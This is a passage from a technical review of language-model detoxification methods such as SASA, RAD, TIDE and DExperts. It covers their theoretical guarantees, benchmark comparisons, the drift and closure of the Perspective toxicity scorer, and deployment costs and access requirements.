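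However, better predictions barely lowered the toxic rate, which was 1.5% with LTLA and 1.6% with TRACE. (The paper's introduction gives 0.254 and 0.015 as average toxicity before and after LTLA, but the full results list them as toxic rates.) Both methods use the same kind of classifier, so the classifier may now be the main limit. There may also be little room for improvement on prompts where the toxic rate is already this low.

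### Guarantees for constraints a program can check

The same lookahead gives a much stronger guarantee when the requirement is a precise rule. In one test, the text had to include a given set of keywords. Yidou-Weng and colleagues combined the hidden Markov model with a finite automaton, a simple program that tracks which keywords are still missing. If a token would leave no possible ending that satisfies the rule, its probability becomes zero. All the outputs contained their keywords, compared with 47.0% for FUDGE, an older method that trains a classifier to look ahead.

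A poor imitation of the language model would make these sentences clumsier, but they would still follow the rule because the automaton checks it exactly. Weng and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't readily extend to properties such as safety or style, which depend on the meaning of the whole text and have no simple logical definition. A developer could guarantee that a model never writes any of 403 banned words, but that would be weak evidence of low toxicity, because Gehman and colleagues found that banning a list of words lowered GPT-2's toxic rate only slightly.

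### Keeping hidden states within a boundary

In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) use control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as an aircraft on course. They treat a text as a path through the model's hidden states and steer it away from regions associated with unwanted meanings. Their method, LiSeCo, uses a learned linear boundary, as SASA does, but it moves the hidden state instead of changing the token probabilities.

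With a linear boundary, the smallest correction has a simple formula, so the program needs no gradients. Let the allowed region contain every state h for which w · h ≤ c. If a state lies outside it, the nearest allowed state is

h − (w · h − c) w / ‖w‖²

For w = (3, 4), c = 5 and h = (3, 2), w · h is 17, which exceeds c by 12. The formula subtracts 12/25 of w from h and gives (1.56, 0.08), which lies on the boundary. It leaves a state unchanged if it is already in the allowed region, whereas DeStein shifts every state.

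Cheng and colleagues prove that the intervention brings the output into the allowed region "in probability". The guarantee applies to the model's internal vectors. It extends to the text only to the extent that the region's boundary separates states that lead to abusive text from those that don't.

A correction in one layer also passes through later layers, which can weaken or distort it. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) addresses this by approximating each layer as a linear function and planning the corrections across layers, again with theoretical performance guarantees. The planning requires full access to the model's internals because it uses each layer's Jacobian, a table of how each output responds to each input.

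### When the toxicity score is wrong

All the toxicity guarantees above rely on a learned score or boundary, and errors in it affect them in different ways.

If the objective has a KL penalty and every score is within ε of its true value, the chosen distribution falls short of the best possible one by at most 2ε on the true objective. The probabilities of individual tokens can still be far off, because errors in two tokens' scores can change the odds between them by a factor of up to exp(2βε), which is about 7 when β = 100 and ε = 0.01.

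Large errors are more serious. Suppose PPO's reward model gives a toxic text 0.9 when the correct score is 0. With β = 10, the "optimal" model gives that text about 8,100 times the weight it should have, relative to other texts. A model closer to this optimum would produce such texts more often.

SASA has the same weakness at the level of tokens. Ko and colleagues attribute its failures in part to an inaccurate boundary and to errors in Perspective, which graded the results. They consider it debatable whether one output that Perspective flagged was toxic.

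In Rectification, underestimating a token's risk loosens the cap by the same amount. If a token has an 80% chance of a toxic ending and the network predicts 30%, the cap is 0.7 instead of 0.2. The second theorem assumes this doesn't happen. Overestimating the risk doesn't break the safety condition, but it suppresses harmless words.

TRACE and LTLA sum exactly over possible continuations, but the classifier's errors carry through to the result, so a coded insult made of ordinary words still gets a high non-toxicity score. LiSeCo may leave a dangerous state unchanged because a badly placed boundary puts it on the allowed side.

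TIDE is vulnerable in another way, because it tests one continuation after another until the score is low enough. If a model always responds to a prompt with abuse and the classifier misses 5% of abusive texts, the chance that at least one of ten continuations passes by mistake is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. TIDE would then stop and treat the prompt as detoxified.

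## What the head-to-head experiments show

The optimality proofs don't establish which method produces the least toxic text; only experiments can. Most papers rerun one or two rival methods and copy the other figures from earlier work. Ko and colleagues did this in their largest table, while Saglam and Kalogerias reran every method they compared and scored all the new output.

### Copied and rerun results in the SASA paper

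In their SASA paper, Ko and colleagues list nine methods for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, but they ran only RAD, SASA and the unmodified model themselves. The results for the other seven methods are identical to those in Deng and Raffel's RAD paper. The unmodified model has an average maximum toxicity of 0.384 and a perplexity of 11.31 in the RAD paper, compared with 0.327 and 6.62 in the SASA paper. As a result, PPLM, at 0.376, appears to make GPT-2 more toxic in the SASA paper, though it has almost no effect relative to the RAD paper's baseline.

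The RAD paper also mixes sources, since it combines new toxicity scores with older perplexities and copies PPO and Quark entirely. This table pairs each figure with the unmodified model's result from the matching experiment:

| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPLM | 0.384 → 0.376 | 25.45 → 32.58 | 28% |
| GeDi | 0.384 → 0.242 | 25.45 → 60.03 | 136% |
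| DExperts | 0.384 → 0.201 | 25.45 → 32.41 | 27% |
| DAPT | 0.384 → 0.270 | 25.45 → 31.21 | 23% |
| PPO | 0.527 → 0.218 | 11.31 → 14.27 | 26% |
| Quark | 0.527 → 0.196 | 11.31 → 12.47 | 10% |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.327 → 0.184 | 6.62 → 7.54 | 14% |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.327 → 0.114 | 6.62 → 10.05 | 52% |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.327 → 0.191 | 6.62 → 10.16 | 53% |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.327 → 0.083 | 6.62 → 12.12 | 83% |

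The seventh copied row, Rectification, has a perplexity of 25.12 but no identifiable baseline, because the two papers that Deng and Raffel name as sources of their copied results are both older than Rectification.

Ko and colleagues say they follow the earlier papers in measuring perplexity with GPT-2 XL, so the choice of evaluator probably doesn't explain the baselines of 25.45, 11.31 and 6.62 for the same model. Differences in sampling or averaging are more likely causes. A few garbled texts can raise a mean considerably. If one continuation in a hundred had a perplexity of 2,000, those texts alone would add 20 to the mean.

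RAD and SASA can be compared within the SASA paper, and PPO can be compared with Quark. The toxicity scores, but not the perplexities, of PPLM, GeDi, DExperts, DAPT and Rectification can be compared with one another and with RAD's scores in the RAD paper. At its strongest setting, SASA raised perplexity by a larger percentage than any other method in the table except GeDi. Percentage rises from different baselines are only a rough guide, but these contradict Ko and colleagues' description of SASA as among the most fluent methods, a description based on its perplexity being below 20.

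### The same methods at two temperatures

Saglam and Kalogerias ran their main comparison on the challenging prompts at temperature 0.1, with three continuations per prompt. They then repeated part of it at temperature 1.0 with 25 continuations. The table gives average maximum toxicity, with perplexity in brackets:

| GPT-2 Large, challenging prompts | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
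| Unmodified | 0.591 (4.13) | 0.912 (7.66) |
| DExperts | 0.527 (4.18) | – |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 (6.63) | – |
| GeDi | 0.297 (7.46) | – |
| DeStein | 0.116 (8.72) | – |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 (5.50) | 0.519 (10.79) |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 (7.21) | 0.366 (12.22) |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.580 (4.18) | 0.501 (11.53) |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.579 (4.20) | 0.448 (13.57) |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.557 (4.17) | – |
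| TIDE | 0.156 (5.53) | 0.324 (13.98) |

At temperature 0.1, DeStein and RAD reduced toxicity the most, excluding RAD settings that raised perplexity to 19 or more. DeStein had a lower toxicity score than RAD but higher perplexity. Linear interpolation between RAD's results at β = 100 and β = 300 gives a toxicity score of about 0.126 at DeStein's perplexity, so the two are nearly tied. However, DeStein interferes more with harmless text. On BOLD's Wikipedia openings, it raised perplexity from 4.80 to 7.22, while RAD at β = 100 raised it to 5.17. GeDi and Toxification Reversal were either clearly worse than RAD on both toxicity and perplexity, or close to it in perplexity with far higher toxicity.

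SASA had almost no effect at temperature 0.1. This is probably not due to a faulty rerun, because the results at temperature 1.0 closely match the original paper. With β = 100, Ko and colleagues reported a toxicity of 0.433 at a perplexity of 13.64, and the rerun gave 0.448 at 13.57.

SASA's recovery at temperature 1.0 was limited to GPT-2, and even there RAD had lower toxicity at lower perplexity. On Qwen3-4B, SASA with β = 100 lowered toxicity only from 0.589 to 0.558, while RAD lowered it to 0.481. Both methods lowered Qwen's perplexity from 7.59 to about 7. Steering should not normally make text more predictable, so the base model may have run without the cut-off for unlikely tokens that SASA and RAD used. Saglam and Kalogerias did generate the base model's text with different software.

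The ranking also reversed on AttaQ, the set of provocative questions on which SASA had its clearest win over RAD. With Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.1, RAD lowered toxicity from 0.222 to 0.113 at a perplexity of 3.92. SASA's best result was 0.169, at a perplexity of 5.17. The original test used Llama 2, so temperature may not be the only cause of the reversal.

Rerunning a rival's method doesn't guarantee a fair test. In the SASA paper, Toxification Reversal raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity on the challenging prompts from 6.88 to 45.78 and left toxicity at 0.773. When Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method, perplexity rose from 4.13 to 6.63 and toxicity nearly halved. Sampling temperature could explain part of this gap, but Leong and colleagues, who developed the method, also reported only a small rise in perplexity on non-toxic prompts.

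#### Why a low temperature disables SASA

Saglam and Kalogerias blame peaked token distributions. At temperature 0.1 one token usually has nearly all the probability, and SASA's adjustments shift too little of it. Whether this explanation works depends on when the program divides by the temperature, which their paper doesn't state. The two orders can give opposite results, as in this invented example with β = 50:

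| | "moron" | "teacher" | "baker" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Normalised margin | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| SASA's probability, temperature 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Temperature 0.1, adjustment first | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.1, division first | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If SASA adjusts the logits first, the program samples from softmax((z + βπ_m) / T). The low temperature then amplifies SASA's adjustment, and "baker" becomes more likely than "moron". If the program divides the logits by T first, it samples from softmax(z/T + βπ_m). The gap between "moron" and "baker" grows from 2 to 20, but SASA still adds only 3.5 in favour of "baker", so "moron" remains more likely.

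The published results suggest that the method divides by the temperature before it detoxifies the distribution. With β = 100, the average continuation had a toxicity of 0.481 at temperature 0.1, while the worst of 25 continuations averaged 0.448 at temperature 1.0. If the method sharpened an already detoxified distribution, a typical continuation would probably not be more toxic than the worst of 25.

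Dividing by the temperature first can't be the whole explanation, though. Since z/T + βπ_m equals (z + Tβπ_m)/T, dividing first at temperature 0.1 has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth and then sharpening the result. A β of 500 should therefore act like a β of 50, which worked well on GPT-2 at temperature 1.0, but toxicity fell only to 0.557.

Nucleus sampling may account for the rest. If the program divides by the temperature before choosing its candidates, "moron" has more than 0.9999 of the probability and is the only candidate left, so β has no effect. On Gemma 2-2B, β = 500 lowered toxicity from 0.547 to 0.283, while perplexity rose from 3.36 to 11.77, so some alternatives must have remained for that model.

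RAD is less vulnerable because its rewards don't have to add up to one. If an insult has a reward of 0.6 and a civil word 0.9, RAD with β = 100 adds 30 in favour of the civil word, enough to overcome a gap of 20. Deng and Raffel also designed RAD to consider a fixed number of candidates, however peaked the distribution is. DExperts selects its candidates by nucleus sampling, which may be why it also did little at temperature 0.1.

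These results favour RAD for applications that use a low temperature, which Saglam and Kalogerias describe as standard for chat. They don't justify dismissing SASA for more varied writing, such as fiction.

### What a low toxicity score can miss

Neither set of comparisons includes human ratings, so both share Perspective's tendency to miss implicit hate (hatred expressed without crude words). Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score for detecting incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. Another test found that Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. Perspective also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the equivalent English insult at 0.97.

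In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) used DExperts to steer GPT-2 Small and generated one continuation per prompt. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen prompts, which express stereotypes without slurs, 1.5% of the continuations generated with DExperts were toxic.

Surana and colleagues interpret this difference as a weakness against implicit hate. But they didn't run the unmodified model on ToxiGen, so the experiment doesn't show how much DExperts helped there. Perspective was also used to score the outputs, so any implicit hate it missed counted as safe, and the true failure rate could be much higher than 1.5%.

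Detoxification can also harm the people it is meant to protect. A method that learns Perspective's bias against African-American English and mentions of minorities can lower its toxicity score by avoiding such text or by handling it badly. Albert Xu and others warned of this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). The same year, Welbl and colleagues found that simple detoxification methods made a model worse at handling text about marginalised groups and in their dialects.

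Filtering training data with Perspective can do similar damage, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that evaluating the resulting model with Perspective cannot reveal it. The comparisons of RAD, SASA and TIDE barely address these harms. Ko and colleagues checked toxicity on prompts about actors and actresses, but a model could pass that check by producing bland text about both. A better test would measure how well each method continues harmless text in different dialects and about different groups.

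### Perplexity depends on the judge

The choice of judge affects more than the order of Llama and Qwen. Saglam and Kalogerias tested four unmodified models with both kinds of judge:

| Challenging prompts, temperature 0.1 | Judge from the same family | Qwen3-14B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.36 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.28 | 4.09 |

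Gemma drops from first to last in fluency and Qwen rises from last to first, while Llama and GPT-2 stay second and third. Saglam and Kalogerias prefer a judge from the same family as the model because differences in training data then don't lower the model's score. But the family's own habits may also score as good writing under such a judge. Neither figure is a neutral measure of fluency.

Perplexity can also penalise successful detoxification. The judge model scores each continuation given its prompt, so after an abusive opening it may assign a civil continuation a lower probability than an abusive one. Some of the rise in perplexity on challenging prompts may therefore reflect a change of subject rather than worse writing. Temperature also has a large effect: lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 nearly halved unmodified GPT-2 Large's perplexity, from 7.66 to 4.13, though human readers might well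 prefer the more varied text produced at the higher temperature.

### Perspective's changes and closure

Perspective has changed over time, often without notice. After one or more updates, about half of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did. Pozzobon and colleagues found that many of these prompts contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". The score of one prompt, about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and that of another, about an Indian technology company, fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Prompts newly counted as toxic often contained swearwords inside longer or unusual words, which the old version had missed.

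The changes probably corrected real errors, but they also mean that methods in the early detoxification papers got credit for avoiding some harmless words. Rescoring also affected methods unequally. Relative to the others, DAPT scored as less toxic than in the published results and UDDIA as more toxic, so a table that mixes old and new scores can rank methods in the wrong order.

The problem can arise within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, about half a year after its launch. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd without generating any new text.

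Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 critique it, 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The survey also describes a circular process in which researchers use Perspective to help select training data and then to score the resulting model. Among the methods compared here, this applies to DAPT, PPO and Quark. TIDE has a related problem because it uses Perspective while generating text.

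Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, citing reduced demand for a standalone tool. Large experiments are already slow because Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for higher usage limits after February 2026. At the free tier's rate of one request per second, scoring 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts takes almost three days per method.

### What can replace it

No existing classifier fully replaces Perspective. Detoxify is the easiest substitute for these experiments, and both UniDetox and the TIDE paper already use it. Researchers can download it and keep using the same version, so its scores won't drift. But its definition of toxicity is largely the same as Perspective's, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

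OpenAI's moderation service is free, but using it could recreate the old dependence on a model that a company can change without changing the service's name. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma have public weights and let users write their own definition of harmful content. A custom definition helps with implicit hate only if the model understands it, and researchers need to publish the exact prompt along with the model version.

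To preserve a link with earlier work, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check how a new classifier differs from Perspective, but not to grade newly generated text. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers calibrated against such labels.

A sound comparison of detoxification methods would rerun every method with the same sampling settings and score all the output with one fixed classifier. It would also use a second classifier that played no part in training or generation, and have people rate a sample that includes implicit hate and harmless text in minority dialects. Pozzobon and colleagues urge researchers to publish the generated texts as well as the averages. Gehman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues published theirs, so anyone can rescore their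 results after Perspective closes.

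## What each method requires in deployment

Many users can't run the method with the best toxicity scores because they lack access to the model's internals or can't tolerate the delay. The two published comparison tables only partly help them choose a method, because each column gives only a yes or no. A classifier used only to select training documents can therefore get the same entry as one that runs on every request.

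### The corrected table

The table below separates the learned parts a method uses only in preparation from those it uses while generating. It leaves out optimality guarantees, which aren't a requirement.

| Method | Retrains the base model | Gradients while generating | Learned parts used only in preparation | Learned parts used while generating | Hand-written template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
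| DAPT | Yes | No | Toxicity classifier | None | No |
| PPO | Yes | No | Reward model | None | No |
| Quark | Yes | No | Toxicity classifier | Special token | No |
| ADLM | Output layer | No | Attribute classifier | Attribute embedding, extra block | No |
| PPLM | No | Yes | None | Toxicity classifier | No |
| GeDi | No | No | None | Class-conditional language model | No |
| DExperts | No | No | None | Expert and anti-expert | No |
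| CriticControl | No | No | BERT reward model | Critic | No |
| RAD | No | No | None | Reward model | No |
| Rectification | No | No | BERT classifier | Risk-prediction model | No |
| Self-Debiasing | No | No | None | None | Yes |
| Toxification Reversal | No | No | None | None | Yes |
| SASA | No | No | None | Fitted boundary | No |
| DeStein | No | No | Perspective, GPT-4 | Fitted directions and weights | In preparation |
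| TIDE | No | No | None | Ready-made toxicity classifier | No |

SASA is marked differently in the two published tables only because the heading changed. Its fitted boundary is a learned module but not an external model.

Both tables mark PPLM as needing no auxiliary module, although it uses the gradient of a trained classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias themselves cite PPLM in their review of earlier work as a method that controls output through auxiliary modules. The newer table also doesn't mark ADLM's extra block and attribute embedding as auxiliary modules.

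DAPT and Quark both use Perspective only before deployment, yet the newer table still marks only Quark.

Toxification Reversal is not marked as using a template in the newer table, although its two prefixes are hand-written. DeStein also uses a hand-written prompt, but only when computing its directions.

TIDE is the hardest to classify. Its user trains nothing, but it uses a toxicity classifier throughout, and Saglam and Kalogerias include classifiers in their auxiliary-module column. If only modules that the user must train counted, TIDE would not count as needing an auxiliary module, but neither would any rival with a published checkpoint. The paper's own experiments used such checkpoints to avoid training the rivals' modules.

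### Access, from text to weights

| Access needed | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Text in, text out | Written instructions, resampling with a filter, MAAD's Detoxifier |
| Next-token log probabilities | GeDi, DExperts, RAD, Rectification, Self-Debiasing |
| Input embeddings | TIDE |
| Hidden states | SASA, CriticControl, DeStein, Toxification Reversal |
| Gradients | PPLM, UDDIA, MuCoLa |
| Permission to change the weights | DAPT, PPO, Quark, ADLM |

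The order runs roughly from access that any customer has to access that only the model's owner or host has, though an interface could return log probabilities but reject embeddings, or do the opposite. Among the hidden-state methods, SASA only reads the states, while DeStein and Toxification Reversal must overwrite them during computation.

#### Log probabilities from commercial interfaces

DExperts and Rectification both worked on versions of GPT-3 with 100 log probabilities per step. OpenAI's documentation still includes an option to return log probabilities, but the limit is now 20 per position, and the company's reasoning models appear to be excluded. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports an error message that rejects such requests for "reasoning models" and expects it for most of the GPT-5 series. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated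 for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Where log probabilities are available, 20 candidate tokens are enough for RAD, whose experiments often used k = 20. Self-Debiasing is harder to apply because it compares each token's probability with and without the template, and a token may appear in only one of the two candidate lists.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. A customer who wants to choose each token must request one token, pick from the list of candidates, append the choice and send everything again. A 500-token answer takes 500 requests, and the interface must let the customer continue a partial answer.

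#### Is TIDE a black-box method?

TIDE starts from the prompt's embeddings, which come from a table that is part of the model's weights. Saglam and Kalogerias also used the average length of that table's rows to choose TIDE's settings for each model. Their claims that TIDE is suited to "truly black-box settings" and needs no access to model parameters are therefore too generous.

The model's host must then accept embeddings in place of text. vLLM, the open-source serving software used in the TIDE experiments, can do this, but the operator must enable the feature, according to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. The document also warns that input of the wrong shape may crash the server, and advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which covers the company's packaged model servers, lists access to the embedding layer or a compatible model as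 a prerequisite. On those servers, the feature works only with vLLM, not with two other serving programs, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang.

A customer who can send only text therefore can't use TIDE but could use MAAD. "Gradient-free" would describe TIDE more accurately. TIDE does suit someone who rents a hosted copy of an open model from an operator that accepts embeddings, though this arrangement is unusual. That customer could download just the embedding table, which takes about one gigabyte for Llama 3.1-8B.

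Even that would be awkward with long prompts. Each trial sends 4,096 numbers per prompt token, so at two bytes per number, a 1,000-token prompt takes 8.2 megabytes. Challenging prompts on this model average about 54 trials, so a single answer would require sending more than 400 megabytes to the server. The server would also have to reprocess the whole prompt in every trial, since the embeddings differ each time. In a chat, a developer could reduce the load by shifting only the latest message, because vLLM accepts a mixture of text and embeddings, but nobody has tested whether TIDE works that way.

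#### What a host can install

RAD, DExperts, GeDi and Rectification all adjust logits, and serving software has a standard way to do this. In vLLM, code called a "logits processor" receives the logits and the tokens so far for every text in the current batch, then returns altered logits. vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* specifies that the operator must load this code when the server starts. Customers can't add their own, but the operator can let them set values such as RAD's β with each request.

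According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, TensorRT-LLM accepts a function with each request, unlike vLLM. For SGLang, the operator must first set a server flag, according to the SGLang edition of the same document.

The right steering strength depends on whether the server divides the logits by the temperature before or after the adjustment. vLLM gives the processor the model's raw logits and samples from the result, which implies that it divides afterwards. At temperature 0.1, this multiplies RAD's adjustment by ten. If the TIDE paper's experiments divided first, as their results suggest, their β of 75 is equivalent to 7.5 in vLLM, and an operator who copied the published value would steer far too hard. Dividing afterwards might also make SASA work at low temperatures.

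SASA needs hidden states, but vLLM's logits processor receives only logits and tokens. vLLM can extract hidden states, but its developers decided against returning them with the answer. Four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 megabytes of hidden states for an 8,000-token text. An example from vLLM instead saves the states to a file, which the program reads after generation.

SASA needs only one vector per candidate, or about 80 kilobytes for ten candidates on a model of this size. But it needs the vectors before it chooses the next token, so a file that arrives after generation is too late. *vLLM Hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) offers a plug-in for programming a model's internals on vLLM. Ko is also SASA's first author, so the plug-in may eventually make it practical to run SASA and DeStein on vLLM.

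### Measured costs

Timings from different papers aren't comparable, because the hardware and software differ. The ratios within each experiment are more useful.

#### DExperts, GeDi and PPLM

Liu and colleagues timed 20-token continuations from GPT-2 Large on one Nvidia Quadro 6000:

| | Seconds per continuation | Relative to GPT-2 Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified or DAPT | 0.094 | 1 |
| DExperts, small modules | 0.186 | 2.0 |
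| DExperts, medium modules | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large modules | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

PPLM was about 100 times slower than GeDi or DExperts with modules of the same size. Deng and Raffel estimated that PPLM needs only four times as many arithmetic operations as ordinary generation, but they assumed one gradient update per token, while the timed version made ten. By their method, ten updates would still need only about 31 times as many operations as ordinary generation, so most of the measured slowdown must come from something other than arithmetic, such as inefficient software.

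Software can slow down DExperts too. When Surana and colleagues reran it on GPT-2 Small with modules of the same size, the time per continuation rose from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Three equally large models should take only about three times as long as one, even if they run one after another, so the tenfold increase is a poor guide to how long a well-built version would take.

#### RAD and SASA

Ko and colleagues measured total running time and memory on Nvidia V100 chips:

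| | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 2.1 hours, 3.1 GB | 2.9 hours, 15.5 GB |
| RAD | 5.5 hours, 4.3 GB | 5.6 hours, 16.7 GB |
| SASA | 2.9 hours, 3.8 GB | 3.1 hours, 17.3 GB |

SASA added only 7% to Llama 2's running time, while RAD nearly doubled it. SASA used slightly more memory than RAD with Llama 2. The test left out RAD's main efficiency measure, reusing earlier computation, so RAD can run faster than these timings suggest. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully optimize any of the implementations they timed.

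The order reverses when the methods are compared by operations per token. Deng and Raffel estimate that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model uses 12.9 billion operations per token and that RAD's reward model adds 3.4 billion, or 26%, with 20 candidates. SASA runs the base model on every candidate, so ten candidates require about 129 billion operations per token, ten times the usual number.

Both results can be true. A chip that generates only a few texts at once spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so it can process extra candidates alongside the first with little added time. A busy server has less idle capacity, so SASA's extra work would take capacity from other customers' requests. RAD seems to need less computation under heavy traffic, although it needs memory to store keys and values for every candidate.

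#### TIDE

Saglam and Kalogerias timed TIDE and RAD on the challenging prompts. The last column follows from the mean and median. Half the prompts finish within the median time, so the slower half must average at least 2 × mean − median.

| Seconds per prompt | RAD, β = 75, mean | TIDE, mean | TIDE, median | TIDE, slower half, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.00 | 8.99 | 3.25 | 14.7 |
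| Gemma 2-2B | 1.17 | 4.54 | 2.25 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.61 | 4.42 | 1.63 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.16 | 2.93 | 1.96 | 3.9 |

TIDE's optimisation takes an average of 9 seconds on Llama, although the paper gives 9 seconds as the maximum. For half the challenging prompts, users would wait almost 15 seconds on average for 20 tokens. A time limit would cut TIDE off on the prompts most likely to produce abuse, because those take the longest.

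The comparison probably favors TIDE, which ran on vLLM, while RAD ran on a research toolkit. In each TIDE iteration, every trial generates 20 tokens one after another, and checking the new embeddings then takes another 20-token continuation. At 3.15 iterations, that makes about 126 successive steps, compared with 20 for an ordinary continuation. The paper nevertheless counts each iteration as a single forward pass because vLLM processes all the trials together.

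Processing trials together shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. The server still generates about 54 continuations to deliver one, so a service already running at capacity would need many times more hardware for such prompts. Ordinary prompts require less computation because TIDE usually stops after one iteration, but on Llama even one iteration takes about 18 continuations.

Scoring also takes time. At the free tier's limit of one request per second, scoring 54 continuations with Perspective would take almost a minute. The researchers thank the Perspective team for raising their limit. An operator would have to run a classifier locally, which Perspective's closure makes necessary anyway.

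### When retraining pays for itself

Retraining costs a lot once and nothing per request. It becomes cheaper than another method after

n = (extra preparation time) / (time saved per continuation)

continuations. Liu and colleagues provide most of the figures for an estimate on a single chip. They trained DAPT for three passes through 63 million tokens. Their GPT-2 Large expert took 14 hours and 35 minutes for 92 million tokens, and at that speed DAPT would take about 30 hours.

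| DAPT compared with | Training time for the other method | Time saved per continuation | DAPT is cheaper after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPLM | Ignored here | 25.3 seconds | 4,300 continuations |
| DExperts, large modules | 16.2 hours | 0.240 seconds | 210,000 continuations |
| DExperts, small modules | 3.1 hours | 0.092 seconds | 1.1 million continuations |

A service that writes 100,000 continuations a day would pass the last figure in 11 days. But DAPT is much less effective than DExperts. A more effective kind of retraining that took ten times as long would need about 12 million continuations to overtake DExperts with small modules.

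Training compute grows with the size of the base model, while a small guide uses the same amount however large the base model is. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD multiplies the compute needed for generation by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large and by 1.03 for LLaMA 65B. They also assume that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as generating one. Under these assumptions, and ignoring the compute used to train RAD's reward model, DAPT would use less total compute than RAD after about 240 million generated tokens on GPT-2 Large and 22 billion on LLaMA 65B.

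At 500 tokens per answer, 22 billion tokens is about 43 million answers. A major provider could reach that number quickly, but a company running a large open model for its own staff might never reach it. The count also restarts whenever the developer retrains.

The same reasoning applies to TIDE, which needs no preparation but generates text more slowly. On challenging prompts with Llama, RAD is about 8 seconds faster per prompt than TIDE. Even if training its reward model took a full day, RAD would take less total time after about 11,000 such prompts, and anyone who downloads a published reward model skips the training. TIDE therefore saves time mainly on small jobs with an unusual definition of toxicity, for which a scorer exists but no suitable reward model does.

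### How providers combine these approaches

Commercial safety systems mostly use methods from the two ends of the access table, one of which is training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, gives a model a written set of principles. According to Surana and colleagues, the model first learns from its own critiques and revisions, then from reinforcement learning with AI feedback. This training needs full access to the weights but adds no separate step when the model answers.

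Classifiers and system prompts work on text alone. Classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can check text from any model. A system prompt is a message that developers place before the conversation to instruct the model how to behave. Both are easier to change than methods that steer each token, because a provider can replace a classifier or edit a system prompt without changing the model or the code that generates text.

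The layers also compensate for one another's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues got much lower toxicity by combining retraining and filtering than by using either alone. A system prompt is probably the weakest layer, judging by how little written instructions helped Llama 2-7B-chat.

### Which method suits which user

An API customer should start with Welbl and colleagues' four-sample filter, using an open classifier. It takes 1.11 requests on average if 10% of answers fail, and 1.88 if half fail. This is far cheaper than TIDE or a separate request for every token, and it works with any model that returns text. For questions that invite harmful answers, the classifier should also take the question as input, because even a polite "yes" can be harmful.

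Users can't watch the answer appear word by word, because the filter has to see the finished text first. If most answers to a certain kind of prompt fail, resampling won't help much. A rewriting model such as MAAD's Detoxifier is then the better option, if the customer can host a one-billion-parameter model and accepts that it will change the style of the text.

**Anyone hosting an open-weights model** can choose among more methods. RAD is the best default for most services. It did well at the low temperatures common in chat, it can run as a logits processor, which serving software already supports, and its relative overhead shrinks as the base model grows. The host should pick a reward model with the same tokenizer as the base model and tune β on its own server. RAD steers each token before the server sends it, so the server can still stream answers to users.

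DExperts is worth considering when the host samples at a higher temperature and has only a few hundred examples of what it wants to avoid. SASA doesn't need a second model, but for now it requires custom server work. PPLM has few advantages here.

A model developer can retrain the model, and a large provider generates so many answers that the training cost per answer soon becomes negligible. Training against a toxicity score, as PPO and Quark do, was much more effective than training on filtered text. However, the developer should evaluate the result with human raters and a different classifier, because automatic scoring appeared to exaggerate the gains. Filtering the model's output is still useful after retraining.

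Developers who publish their weights have a further reason to retrain. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the logits processor, the filter or the system prompt, so only changes to the weights reach those users. REPO is the most promising retraining method for this purpose, but researchers have tested it only on small models.
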